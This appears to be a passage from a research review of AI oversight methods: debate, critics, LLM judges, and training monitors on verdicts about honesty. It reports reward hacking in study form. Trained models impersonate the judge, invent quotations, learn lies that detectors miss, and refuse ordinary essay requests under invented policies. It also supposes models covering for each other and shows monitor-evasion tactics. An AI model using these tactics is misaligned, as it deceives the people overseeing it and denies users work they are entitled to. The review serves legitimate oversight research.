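Most early experiments on debate used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people who had limited access to the passage. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that was hidden from the judge, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found gains in the same kind of setting in 2024, with human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy, and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But that year Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

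Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage on reading questions shrinks when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the early gains came from debaters finding the right quotation, which is useful but different from helping a judge weigh evidence that both sides have already seen.

A verdict on honesty can resemble either case. In the airline example, the chatbot may have opened the refund policy 2,000 lines earlier in a log that the judge has no time to read. One debater can quote the policy, and the other can add the next paragraph if the quotation leaves out an exception. This is much like a debate about a hidden passage, so there is some reason to expect debate to work here.

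An agent's private reasoning can also serve as the hidden passage. *Trilemma* (2026) tests how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. An LLM judge first looks for deception in everything an agent did and wrote to others. A second judge then reads the private reasoning behind each message the first one flagged. If an agent gave a misleading reason for its choice, the label "misdirection" stands only if the private reasoning shows that the agent knew this wasn't its real reason. Otherwise the label changes to "no deception". A debater who had read the private reasoning could quote the decisive sentence to a judge who hadn't.

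But when the reasoning contains such a sentence, a developer can show it to the judge without a debate. Debate would be more valuable when the logs and the reasoning leave the motive unclear, but then the debaters have no hidden text to reveal and can only offer interpretations of evidence the judge already has. Hard judgements of intent therefore resemble the experiments in which debate helped least.

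### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues studied debates of this less favourable kind, in which the judge sees all the evidence. Their design is also unusually close to checking a verdict. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it. A critic built on the same model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. They compare this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer argues for its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than consultancy in which the model can be assigned a false answer to defend.

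The study tested five pairs of models on either 976 programming problems or 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. It scored the judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. It also included a reading of a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

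| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
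| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those pairs it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. Because a better critic and a judge that checks always occurred together, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairs is also a very small sample, and the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

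In every pair, the stronger model was better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, but debate improved only three of the five judges. This generator–verifier gap was therefore not enough to make debate work. The three judges that improved were the ones whose critic was better than they were at the same checking task. So even if judging harm turns out to be easier than behaving well, a developer couldn't assume that a critic would improve the verdicts.

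When debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic might, for example, offer an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could work through it, but few verdicts on intent can be tested so directly.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the whole debate. A developer who wants more accurate verdicts could therefore use one independent critique and skip the replies. The replies may still matter when a critic is trying to mislead the judge, but the experiment didn't test that because its critics could choose their own side.

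The successful judges also scored within three points of the critic itself. A developer that trusted the critic could ask it for the verdict and do without the judge. Debate is useful when the developer trusts only the weaker model and wants it to benefit from the stronger model's ability without having to trust what the stronger model says. These results don't show how well this works when the stronger model is dishonest, which is a harder question.

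### People gain more than AI judges

Human judges improved in a more recent experiment, which Carro and colleagues described in October 2026. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about one of these pairs, and chose the statement they thought was true before and after reading it. About half of the judges held a false general belief about the topic, which made the false statement look more plausible.

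Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028). In the consultancy group, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

The 16-point gain is large partly because accuracy started so low. People began at 41.3%, below the 50% they would get by guessing, because their beliefs misled them. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and with a group that size, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The debates probably weakened some false beliefs, but people were still wrong about two times in five.

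Some ways of combining or selecting judgements did better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in small groups did not raise accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Among people who had read debates, keeping only answers given with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%. Only 27.6% of answers met that threshold, so a developer who used this filter would need another way to settle the rest.

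AI judges read the same debates, with much less consistent results.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

After debate, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma 3 4B got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed a decline that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (p = .041), so it may simply be easy to persuade to abandon a right answer.

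These models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The same is probably true of a monitor's teacher on routine verdicts. In the experiments with hidden passages, by contrast, the judges started near chance and had little accuracy to lose.

The researchers also told some AI judges to start with a false belief about the topic but left them free to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. In this group, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%, which still left Gemini wrong about four times in five. These figures may partly reflect obedience to the instruction, rather than how a judge would treat a belief it had acquired in training. Even so, they are a reason for caution about giving an LLM judge a strong description of what misconduct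 looks like and relying on debate to correct any mistakes that result.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat stronger than the judge, because an equally strong judge gains little and a far weaker one can't follow the arguments. The results with AI judges roughly fit this, but those with human judges fit less well, because people presumably knew the least relative to the debaters and still improved.

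### Rhetoric and the order of speaking

In all of these experiments, debaters could win by being persuasive as well as by being right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports a test of how much persuasion matters when the facts stay the same. The researchers took four detective stories with known culprits and had one model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices: repeated emphasis on an early impression, needless length, logical fallacies, or professional jargon. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and said who was guilty.

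The devices moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect. The estimates for the separate devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which device works best or whether each one works.

The researchers had also screened the rewritten debates with six AI judges, keeping a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from devices that had already worked on an AI judge, and an ordinary long-winded argument might have less effect. But the screening makes the test more like a situation where somebody is searching for arguments that win.

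Noticing the manipulation seemed to help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. But people who rejected an argument for other reasons may also have been more willing to call it biased afterwards.

People who explained their decision in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who cited other things, such as motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This is only a correlation, and some stories may have had better physical evidence than others. The result is still discouraging for debates about intent, where motive is in dispute and there may be no physical evidence.

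Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may not be the cause, because each story had a fixed order. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two stories where it spoke first may just have been easier to solve. If the groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was around 52%, hardly better than choosing a suspect at random. The study had no judges who decided without a debate, so it can't show whether debate made judges more or less accurate.

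### Advisers who try to agree

Debaters who must defend an assigned answer can't admit that the other side has a point. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure that lets two strong models do so. The models look for the exact step on which they disagree, examine the evidence for it, and may adopt each other's answers. A weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides. The test used questions from three very hard multiple-choice exams, limited to those on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer.

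| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers arguing independently | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

The debates did not help these judges decide which model to believe. The judges did no better than the 50% they would have got by picking at random between the two models' answers, one of which was always right because of how the researchers selected the questions. They still scored far higher than judges without help, who had to choose among all the options, because they could narrow the choice to those two answers. Judges did better with two independent advisers who did not respond to each other than they did with debate.

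Collaboration beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of exam, judge and advisers. When Jiang and colleagues ranked judges by ability for one pair of advisers, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with collaboration than with debate. The stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate with collaboration, perhaps because they could learn from real disagreement between the advisers.

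The collaborative judges did little checking, though. The advisers reached agreement in about 98% of discussions, and in one analysis the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the advisers agreed on the right answer. They sometimes agreed on a wrong one, and a judge who always chose the better model's answer would have scored 64.6% without any discussion.

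That may be acceptable for exam questions if both advisers are honest, which the researchers assume, but it is a poor safeguard for verdicts on AI systems. Suppose two copies of a model review a log in which a third copy misled a customer. They may agree that the behaviour was fine because they share its standards or because they are protecting it, and a weak judge would approve their conclusion almost every time. A debater assigned to attack the behaviour would at least show the judge the case against it.

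### Debates about harm and values

None of the experiments described so far asked judges to decide whether an AI system had behaved badly. Published debate experiments on that question seem very scarce. The clearest example is *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which studies harm.

Researchers collected 11,100 replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules, and had people score how harmful each reply was. In the debate, a critic argues that a reply is unsafe, a defender offers innocent interpretations, and a judge scores the reply. With the small model Qwen3-14B, the judge's agreement with the human labels improved.

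| Method | Kappa with human labels | Cost per 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 | $1.24 |
| One round of debate | 0.70 | $2.87 |
| Three rounds | 0.73 | $4.13 |
| Five rounds | 0.72 | $4.66 |
| GPT-4o judging alone | 0.76 | $9.03 |

This study is the best evidence that debate can improve verdicts on harm. As with code and puzzles, most of the gain (about three-quarters) came from the opening exchange. But GPT-4o, a larger model, agreed with people slightly more when judging alone than the small model did after its best debate. A developer who wants the most accurate verdicts may therefore gain more from a better judge than from a better procedure. The study didn't test whether debate would improve GPT-4o's verdicts too.

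It is also unclear why the small model improved. Three rounds of debate used more than three times as much computation as no debate, which may account for some of the benefit. Lin and colleagues didn't report results for a judge that reasoned alone with the same amount of computation, or for one that heard only the critic. Such comparisons would help separate the effect of having an opponent from that of the extra computation.

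The way the replies were labelled could also make GPT-4o look somewhat more accurate than it is. A reply went to a second human reviewer if the first person's score differed too much from the scores of GPT-4o and another model. Reviewers didn't see the models' scores, but mistakes that the first person shared with both models would have escaped review. And since every prompt had a plainly harmful goal, people mostly had to decide how much the reply helped. Financial advice or counselling would be a harder test, because raters disagree about the standard itself.

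In related work, several models discuss an answer as a panel and rate its quality. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, describes one such system whose ratings correlated with people's ratings roughly 10–16% better than a single model's did. Judging quality is closer to judging harm than solving a mathematics problem is, because nobody can compute the right answer for either. But discussing an answer until the panel reaches a rating doesn't test whether an opponent can expose a false verdict.

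When a verdict depends on values, debate may change very little. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 moral and subjective questions, such as whether to break a promise or the law. The questions had no agreed answers, so instead of accuracy the researchers measured how often the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, took the same side when different models argued the same question. It did so 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% after consultancy.

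So the judge mostly kept to one view of each dilemma, whoever was arguing. Some of those views may have been well founded, since most people would prefer one option in many of the dilemmas. But a judge with a firm and mistaken idea of how much risk makes a reply harmful would be just as hard to persuade.

The judge was more affected by speaking order. In sequential debates it favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing of models, presumably because the first speaker could not reply to the final argument. Experimenters can avoid this by having both sides write at the same time and then showing the judge each debate in both orders.

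Carro and colleagues also examined the assumption behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They note that most experiments treat a debater as lying whenever it defends the wrong answer, although it may believe that answer. To get closer to real lying, they first recorded each model's own view by asking the same question several times and in different words, then had it argue both sides. All four models won more often when arguing for what they appeared to believe. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments without seeing the debates, it rated the ones against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. A checker who reads one well-written defence of a verdict may therefore misjudge how the same case would fare against an opponent.

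The models could also choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's own view, the model often switched to the side the judge was likely to prefer. An honest verdict on an AI system will sometimes be unwelcome to the judge, and if both debaters can choose their positions, there may be nobody to argue for it.

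## Whether a judge stays reliable when outputs are selected to satisfy it

Most tests of LLM judges measure accuracy on outputs that were not selected for scoring well with the judge. When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the training favours whatever the judge scores highly, which includes both good outputs and bad ones that the judge wrongly rates as good. The judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor predictor of the proportion of each.

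Suppose a judge misses 5% of deceptive reports, at random. A single deceptive report then has a 95% chance of being caught. If an agent writes 20 deceptive versions and a developer keeps the one that the judge rates most honest, the chance that the kept version gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The judge's error rate on each version is still 5%, but it only has to miss one of the 20 for a deceptive report to be selected and accepted as honest.

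### Picking the best of N

Reddy M and Karmakar analyse a simple version of this, called best-of-N selection, in which a model produces *N* outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Let *P* be the judge's score for an output and *G* its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*, then

*G* = *ρP* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *Z*

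where *Z* is the part of quality that the judge's score doesn't reflect. Choosing the output with the highest *P* gives no information about *Z*, so *Z* averages zero for the winner, and the expected gain in true quality is *ρ* times the expected maximum of *N* draws.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is expected to be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the best of 16 outputs with a perfect judge therefore raises true quality by 1.77 standard deviations on average, while a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality raises it by only 0.88. The judge's own score for the selected output averages 1.77 in both cases.

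| Candidates | Judge's score for the winner | True quality if *ρ* = 0.5 | True quality if *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |

The more candidates a developer chooses from, the more the judge overrates the winner. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the developer would need almost 3,000 candidates to get the improvement a perfect judge would give with 16.

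In this model, selection always helps, though by less than the scores suggest. Real judges can do better or worse than the model predicts. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, a deliberately shallow judge scored short programs by their surface features. The true quality of the selected program peaked at around 512 candidates and by 2,048 had fallen almost back to that of a random program. LLM judges of ordinary code did much better than expected from their low correlation with the truth, because they ranked the top candidates well.

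Reddy M and Karmakar also had a language model try to persuade the judge to give higher scores, but it failed. Selecting the top-scoring answers from a pool of honest attempts did produce scores well above true quality, so a developer can get inflated scores without having a deceptive model.

### Judges tested on outputs that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how safety judges perform on selected outputs. Researchers collected four open models' replies to harmful requests and ran a judge called StrongREJECT on them. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies it had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

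Four other safety judges graded a balanced sample of these replies, on which guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy varied with the topic, the model that wrote the reply and the method used to obtain it, but was often close to chance. For example, on replies to undisguised requests, one judge scored 45% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote them and 58% when Gemma 27B did.

The test is hard by design. The labellers didn't label the replies that StrongREJECT had cleared, most of which were probably refusals that any judge would get right. The results therefore don't mean that safety judges are near chance on ordinary conversations. The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge with a different definition of harm would score lower.

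Still, the replies that one judge got wrong were hard for the others too. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, and averaging their scores didn't solve the problem. So a developer can't assume that a second judge will catch the replies that got past the first through selection. It did help to collect several flagged replies to the same request before concluding that a model had complied.

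### An apology at the start

Some of a judge's errors are systematic, because the same feature shifts its verdict on many different outputs. The normal model doesn't account for these errors, because it represents all error as random variation between outputs.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this by asking 11 LLM judges which of two replies was safer. The replies were identical except that one began with an apology for not being able to answer. The right answer is a tie, since both contain the same material, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic reply almost every time. Most of the other judges also preferred it, but Command R preferred the one without the apology.

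The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's replies changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably better at ignoring the apologies, so a developer who picks a judge by its agreement with people could still pick one that is easy to mislead.

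Newer judges are mostly harder to sway. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed sentences before or after 600 replies and found that the verdicts of most of their eight judges barely changed. But adding a one-line refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, compared with 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict only reduced this to 18.2%. A stricter prompt telling it to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content reduced it to 1.7%.

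That is an encouraging result for developers who know which weakness to look for. Training, however, can find weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

### What training adds

A model that is scored on many outputs can learn which features raise the score, then use them every time. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to satisfy the judge that rewards it without doing the task well.

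*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a "gold" model in place of human preferences and training another model on scores from an imitation of the gold model. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), true reward (the gold model's score) at first rose with the square root of the trained model's distance from its starting point, then stalled or fell beyond some distance.

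Aouad and colleagues ask how much more labelled data would help. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *σ* is the spread in quality between answers, *K* is how far training moves the model, *M* is the number of labelled comparisons, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When labels are the limiting factor, the gain grows very slowly. With *p* = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%. Their experiments, with a large model supplying the labels, fitted this pattern closely. For harm, where each label may need several careful raters, buying enough labels to make hard optimisation safe could be very expensive.

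### Learning which lies get through

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the same problem with judgements of honesty. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant's log records that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children.

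The experiment simulated raters who prefer a lie if they don't notice it. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1, and a lie caught by a detector that read the model's activations earned −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies and misses the rest at random, a lie earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points on average. Lying would then earn more on average than telling the truth only if the detector caught less than a third of lies.

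In practice the detector had to be much better than that. When it caught less than about 70–75% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of their answers. These models had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed, so its average accuracy no longer mattered much. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, one trained model lied in 8% of its answers.

Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, rather than from their own attempts, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic lie detectors. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the models had little chance to discover which lies the detectors missed. Penalising models for moving far from an honest starting point also helped. The models were small and the raters simulated, so the exact threshold probably won't apply to other systems.

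Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label training data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) also uses it only for labelling, because models trained directly to lower a monitor's score can learn to evade the monitor.

### Training against a judge, with and without a critic

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, although most experiments have used it only to help a judge decide. In theory, an opponent that looks for flaws in every answer should make reward hacking harder. An early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. Training consultants, who try to persuade a judge without facing an opponent, produced no such gain.

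The strongest evidence so far comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on an LLM judge's scores.) The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. The debate version worked as follows:

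1. The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

In the comparison condition, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a third condition that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

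| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's tricks carried over to new problems more easily than her mathematical skill did, probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem.

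With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was also higher, closing about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain was only two points, from four training runs with a critic and three without, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. They consider the lasting accuracy more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines after its peak is hard to use safely.

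### The critic also learns to exploit the judge

Bob was rewarded whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, so he too had a reason to mislead it. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

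Even with the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities. One version of his instructions included confirming correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward outweighed the instruction.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about the honesty of Bob, the critic, in itself, because after training a developer would use only Alice's first answer, which here would be the verdict on an AI system. Bob's dishonesty would matter if his objections taught Alice to avoid correct verdicts that are easy to attack, such as a finding of intent based on a pattern of behaviour instead of a single quotation.

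Accuracy fell when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often failed to catch them. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached without a reply. A program could catch an invented quotation from an agent's log by searching for it, but a search wouldn't catch an invented motive.

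The researchers also trained Bob on correct answers to see what limited him. He learned to recognise wrong solutions, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues' models detected flaws that they didn't describe. A critic may detect that a verdict is wrong and still be unable to convince a weak checker.

Wells and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with their critic. Their experiment, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the solutions became more accurate. But the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems, and they restricted its reasoning, so it is hard to tell which difference between the experiments mattered. In both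 experiments, the critic exploited the judge when the rules allowed it.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar benefit from critics without training them. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and used a weaker judge to select among them. On programming problems, stronger selection made the judge more confident but the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic countered this. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by 20 points even without a critic. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of typical ones made no clear difference. A second round of argument helped on two kinds of task but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

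These results support using a critic during training, but only if the judge can also resist being misled by the critic. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution, finding that even slight noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

### When there is no answer key

Kenton and colleagues could see the reward hacking because the mathematics problems had known answers. Without those answers, they would have seen only Alice's reward rising, as it would if training were going well.

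In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be on open-ended requests. They trained smaller judges to imitate a large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores and had the reference judge assess the results.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge (alpha) | Reference judge's scores during training |
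|---|---|---|
| 14B model, no written reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B model, no written reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B model that reasons first | 0.86 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary outputs didn't predict how well training with it would work. Training with the judge that agreed least produced the best results, as measured by the reference judge.

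The researchers found that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B judge had stopped answering requests in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, for example, it refused, invented a policy against writing such essays, and praised its own refusal in a note. It used the same strategy in the other outputs. The reference judge gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about them. On a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model's outputs were preferred to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

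Bad verdicts on honesty or intent could be much harder to notice than a refusal given in place of an essay. Suppose a developer trains a model to write verdicts on whether agents deceived their users, and rewards it when a weaker checker accepts a verdict. If the checker tends to accept any verdict that quotes the agent's reasoning, the model will learn to include a quotation whether or not it is relevant. The acceptance rate might rise from 80% to 95%, and the verdicts would look better supported. Someone would have to investigate the cases again to discover that the verdicts had become less accurate.

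For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a stronger judge that plays no part in training. That would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge. But in Liu and colleagues' study, the same trick worked on both the training judge and a much larger reference judge.

Cundy and Gleave could measure deception because they defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the supplied facts. A developer could similarly test some verdicts on honesty by holding out cases where the log shows whether the model was honest, then checking whether accuracy on them falls as the acceptance rate rises. For intent, the nearest equivalent is a set of models with planted goals. The developer would detect a problem with these only if the trained model's methods of persuading the judge also worked on the planted cases. A model could learn to write convincing false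 verdicts about natural behaviour while still getting the planted cases right.

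## Whether checked verdicts are better training labels for small monitors

Suppose an insurance company wants a monitor that flags dishonest replies from its claims assistant. A developer could train one on a strong model's verdicts as follows:

1. Collect several thousand of the assistant's replies, including enough dishonest ones to learn from.
2. Ask a strong model, the teacher, to label each reply honest or dishonest and give its reasons.
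3. Check the labels, for instance by having another model criticise each verdict, and correct or discard those that fail.
4. Train the small model to predict the label from the conversation.
5. Test it on new replies labelled by somebody else, such as staff who compare each reply with the customer's policy.

The labels in step 5 have to be independent of both the teacher and the checker. If the teacher supplied them, the monitor would be marked correct for repeating the teacher's mistakes, and a checking step that corrected those mistakes would seem to make the monitor worse.

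### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose the teacher mislabels one reply in ten at random. Among 200 similar replies that misstate a deadline, about 180 will have the right label. A monitor that learns the usual label for such replies can get nearly all of them right, so it can be more accurate than its training labels.

Systematic errors in a teacher's labels don't average out. If the teacher labels every reply that opens with an apology as honest, every lie that opens with one is mislabelled. The monitor learns this rule, and more examples from the same teacher reinforce it.

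More accurate labels may not produce a better monitor. Suppose 150 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, of which 100 are random slips and 50 are apologetic lies labelled honest. One checker corrects 90 of the slips and none of the apologetic lies, leaving 60 errors. Another corrects 40 of the apologetic lies but overturns 50 correct verdicts at random, leaving 160 errors. The second checker makes the labels less accurate than before, but it may produce the better monitor because most apologetic lies now have the right label.

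Real labelling errors are usually part random and part systematic, and a small dataset has few similar examples over which the random ones can average out. To judge whether a checker's labels will help a monitor, a developer needs to know which kinds of reply are still mislabelled after checking, as well as the checker's correction rate and false-overturn rate.

### Raising the teacher's ceiling

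A monitor that learns its teacher's systematic errors will repeat them, so the teacher's accuracy roughly limits the monitor's. A student model can exceed that limit by using knowledge of its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger student learns from a smaller teacher's labels. Averaged over 15 language tasks, the teachers were 79.2% accurate and the students reached 82.5%. Some of the questions that the teacher got wrong were ones the student would have got right if trained on correct labels. The student trained on the teacher's labels still got 71.9% of these right.

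A small monitor, by contrast, usually knows less than its teacher, so it will probably copy more of the teacher's mistakes.

One proposal for raising the limit on a small monitor's accuracy is to train it with an amplified teacher, a strong model whose verdicts are improved by critique, debate or extra computation. This is attractive because the developer pays for the improvement only once. At one cent per verdict, debating 10,000 training examples would cost $100, while debating a million conversations a day would cost $10,000 a day.

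Better labels help only if the monitor can predict them from what it reads. An amplified teacher might rerun an agent's task 80 times and establish that the agent meant to deceive. A monitor that sees only one transcript can't learn to predict that label if the transcript contains no sign of the motive. The problem is smaller for harm, because the decisive passage is often in the reply itself.

### Blind spots that the checker shares

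Checking removes a teacher's systematic errors only if the checker makes different mistakes. Suppose a teacher gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and a checker would catch 60 of them if its errors were independent of the teacher's. If 70 of the 100 come from a blind spot that both models share, such as a tendency to trust apologies, the checker misses all 70 and catches 60% of the other 30, which is 18.

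That leaves 82 wrong verdicts, and 85% of them come from the shared blind spot, up from 70% before the check. If the other errors were scattered, the checker has mainly removed mistakes that training might have averaged out anyway. It also has much less room for error, since it now breaks even at a false-overturn rate of 2% instead of 6.7%.

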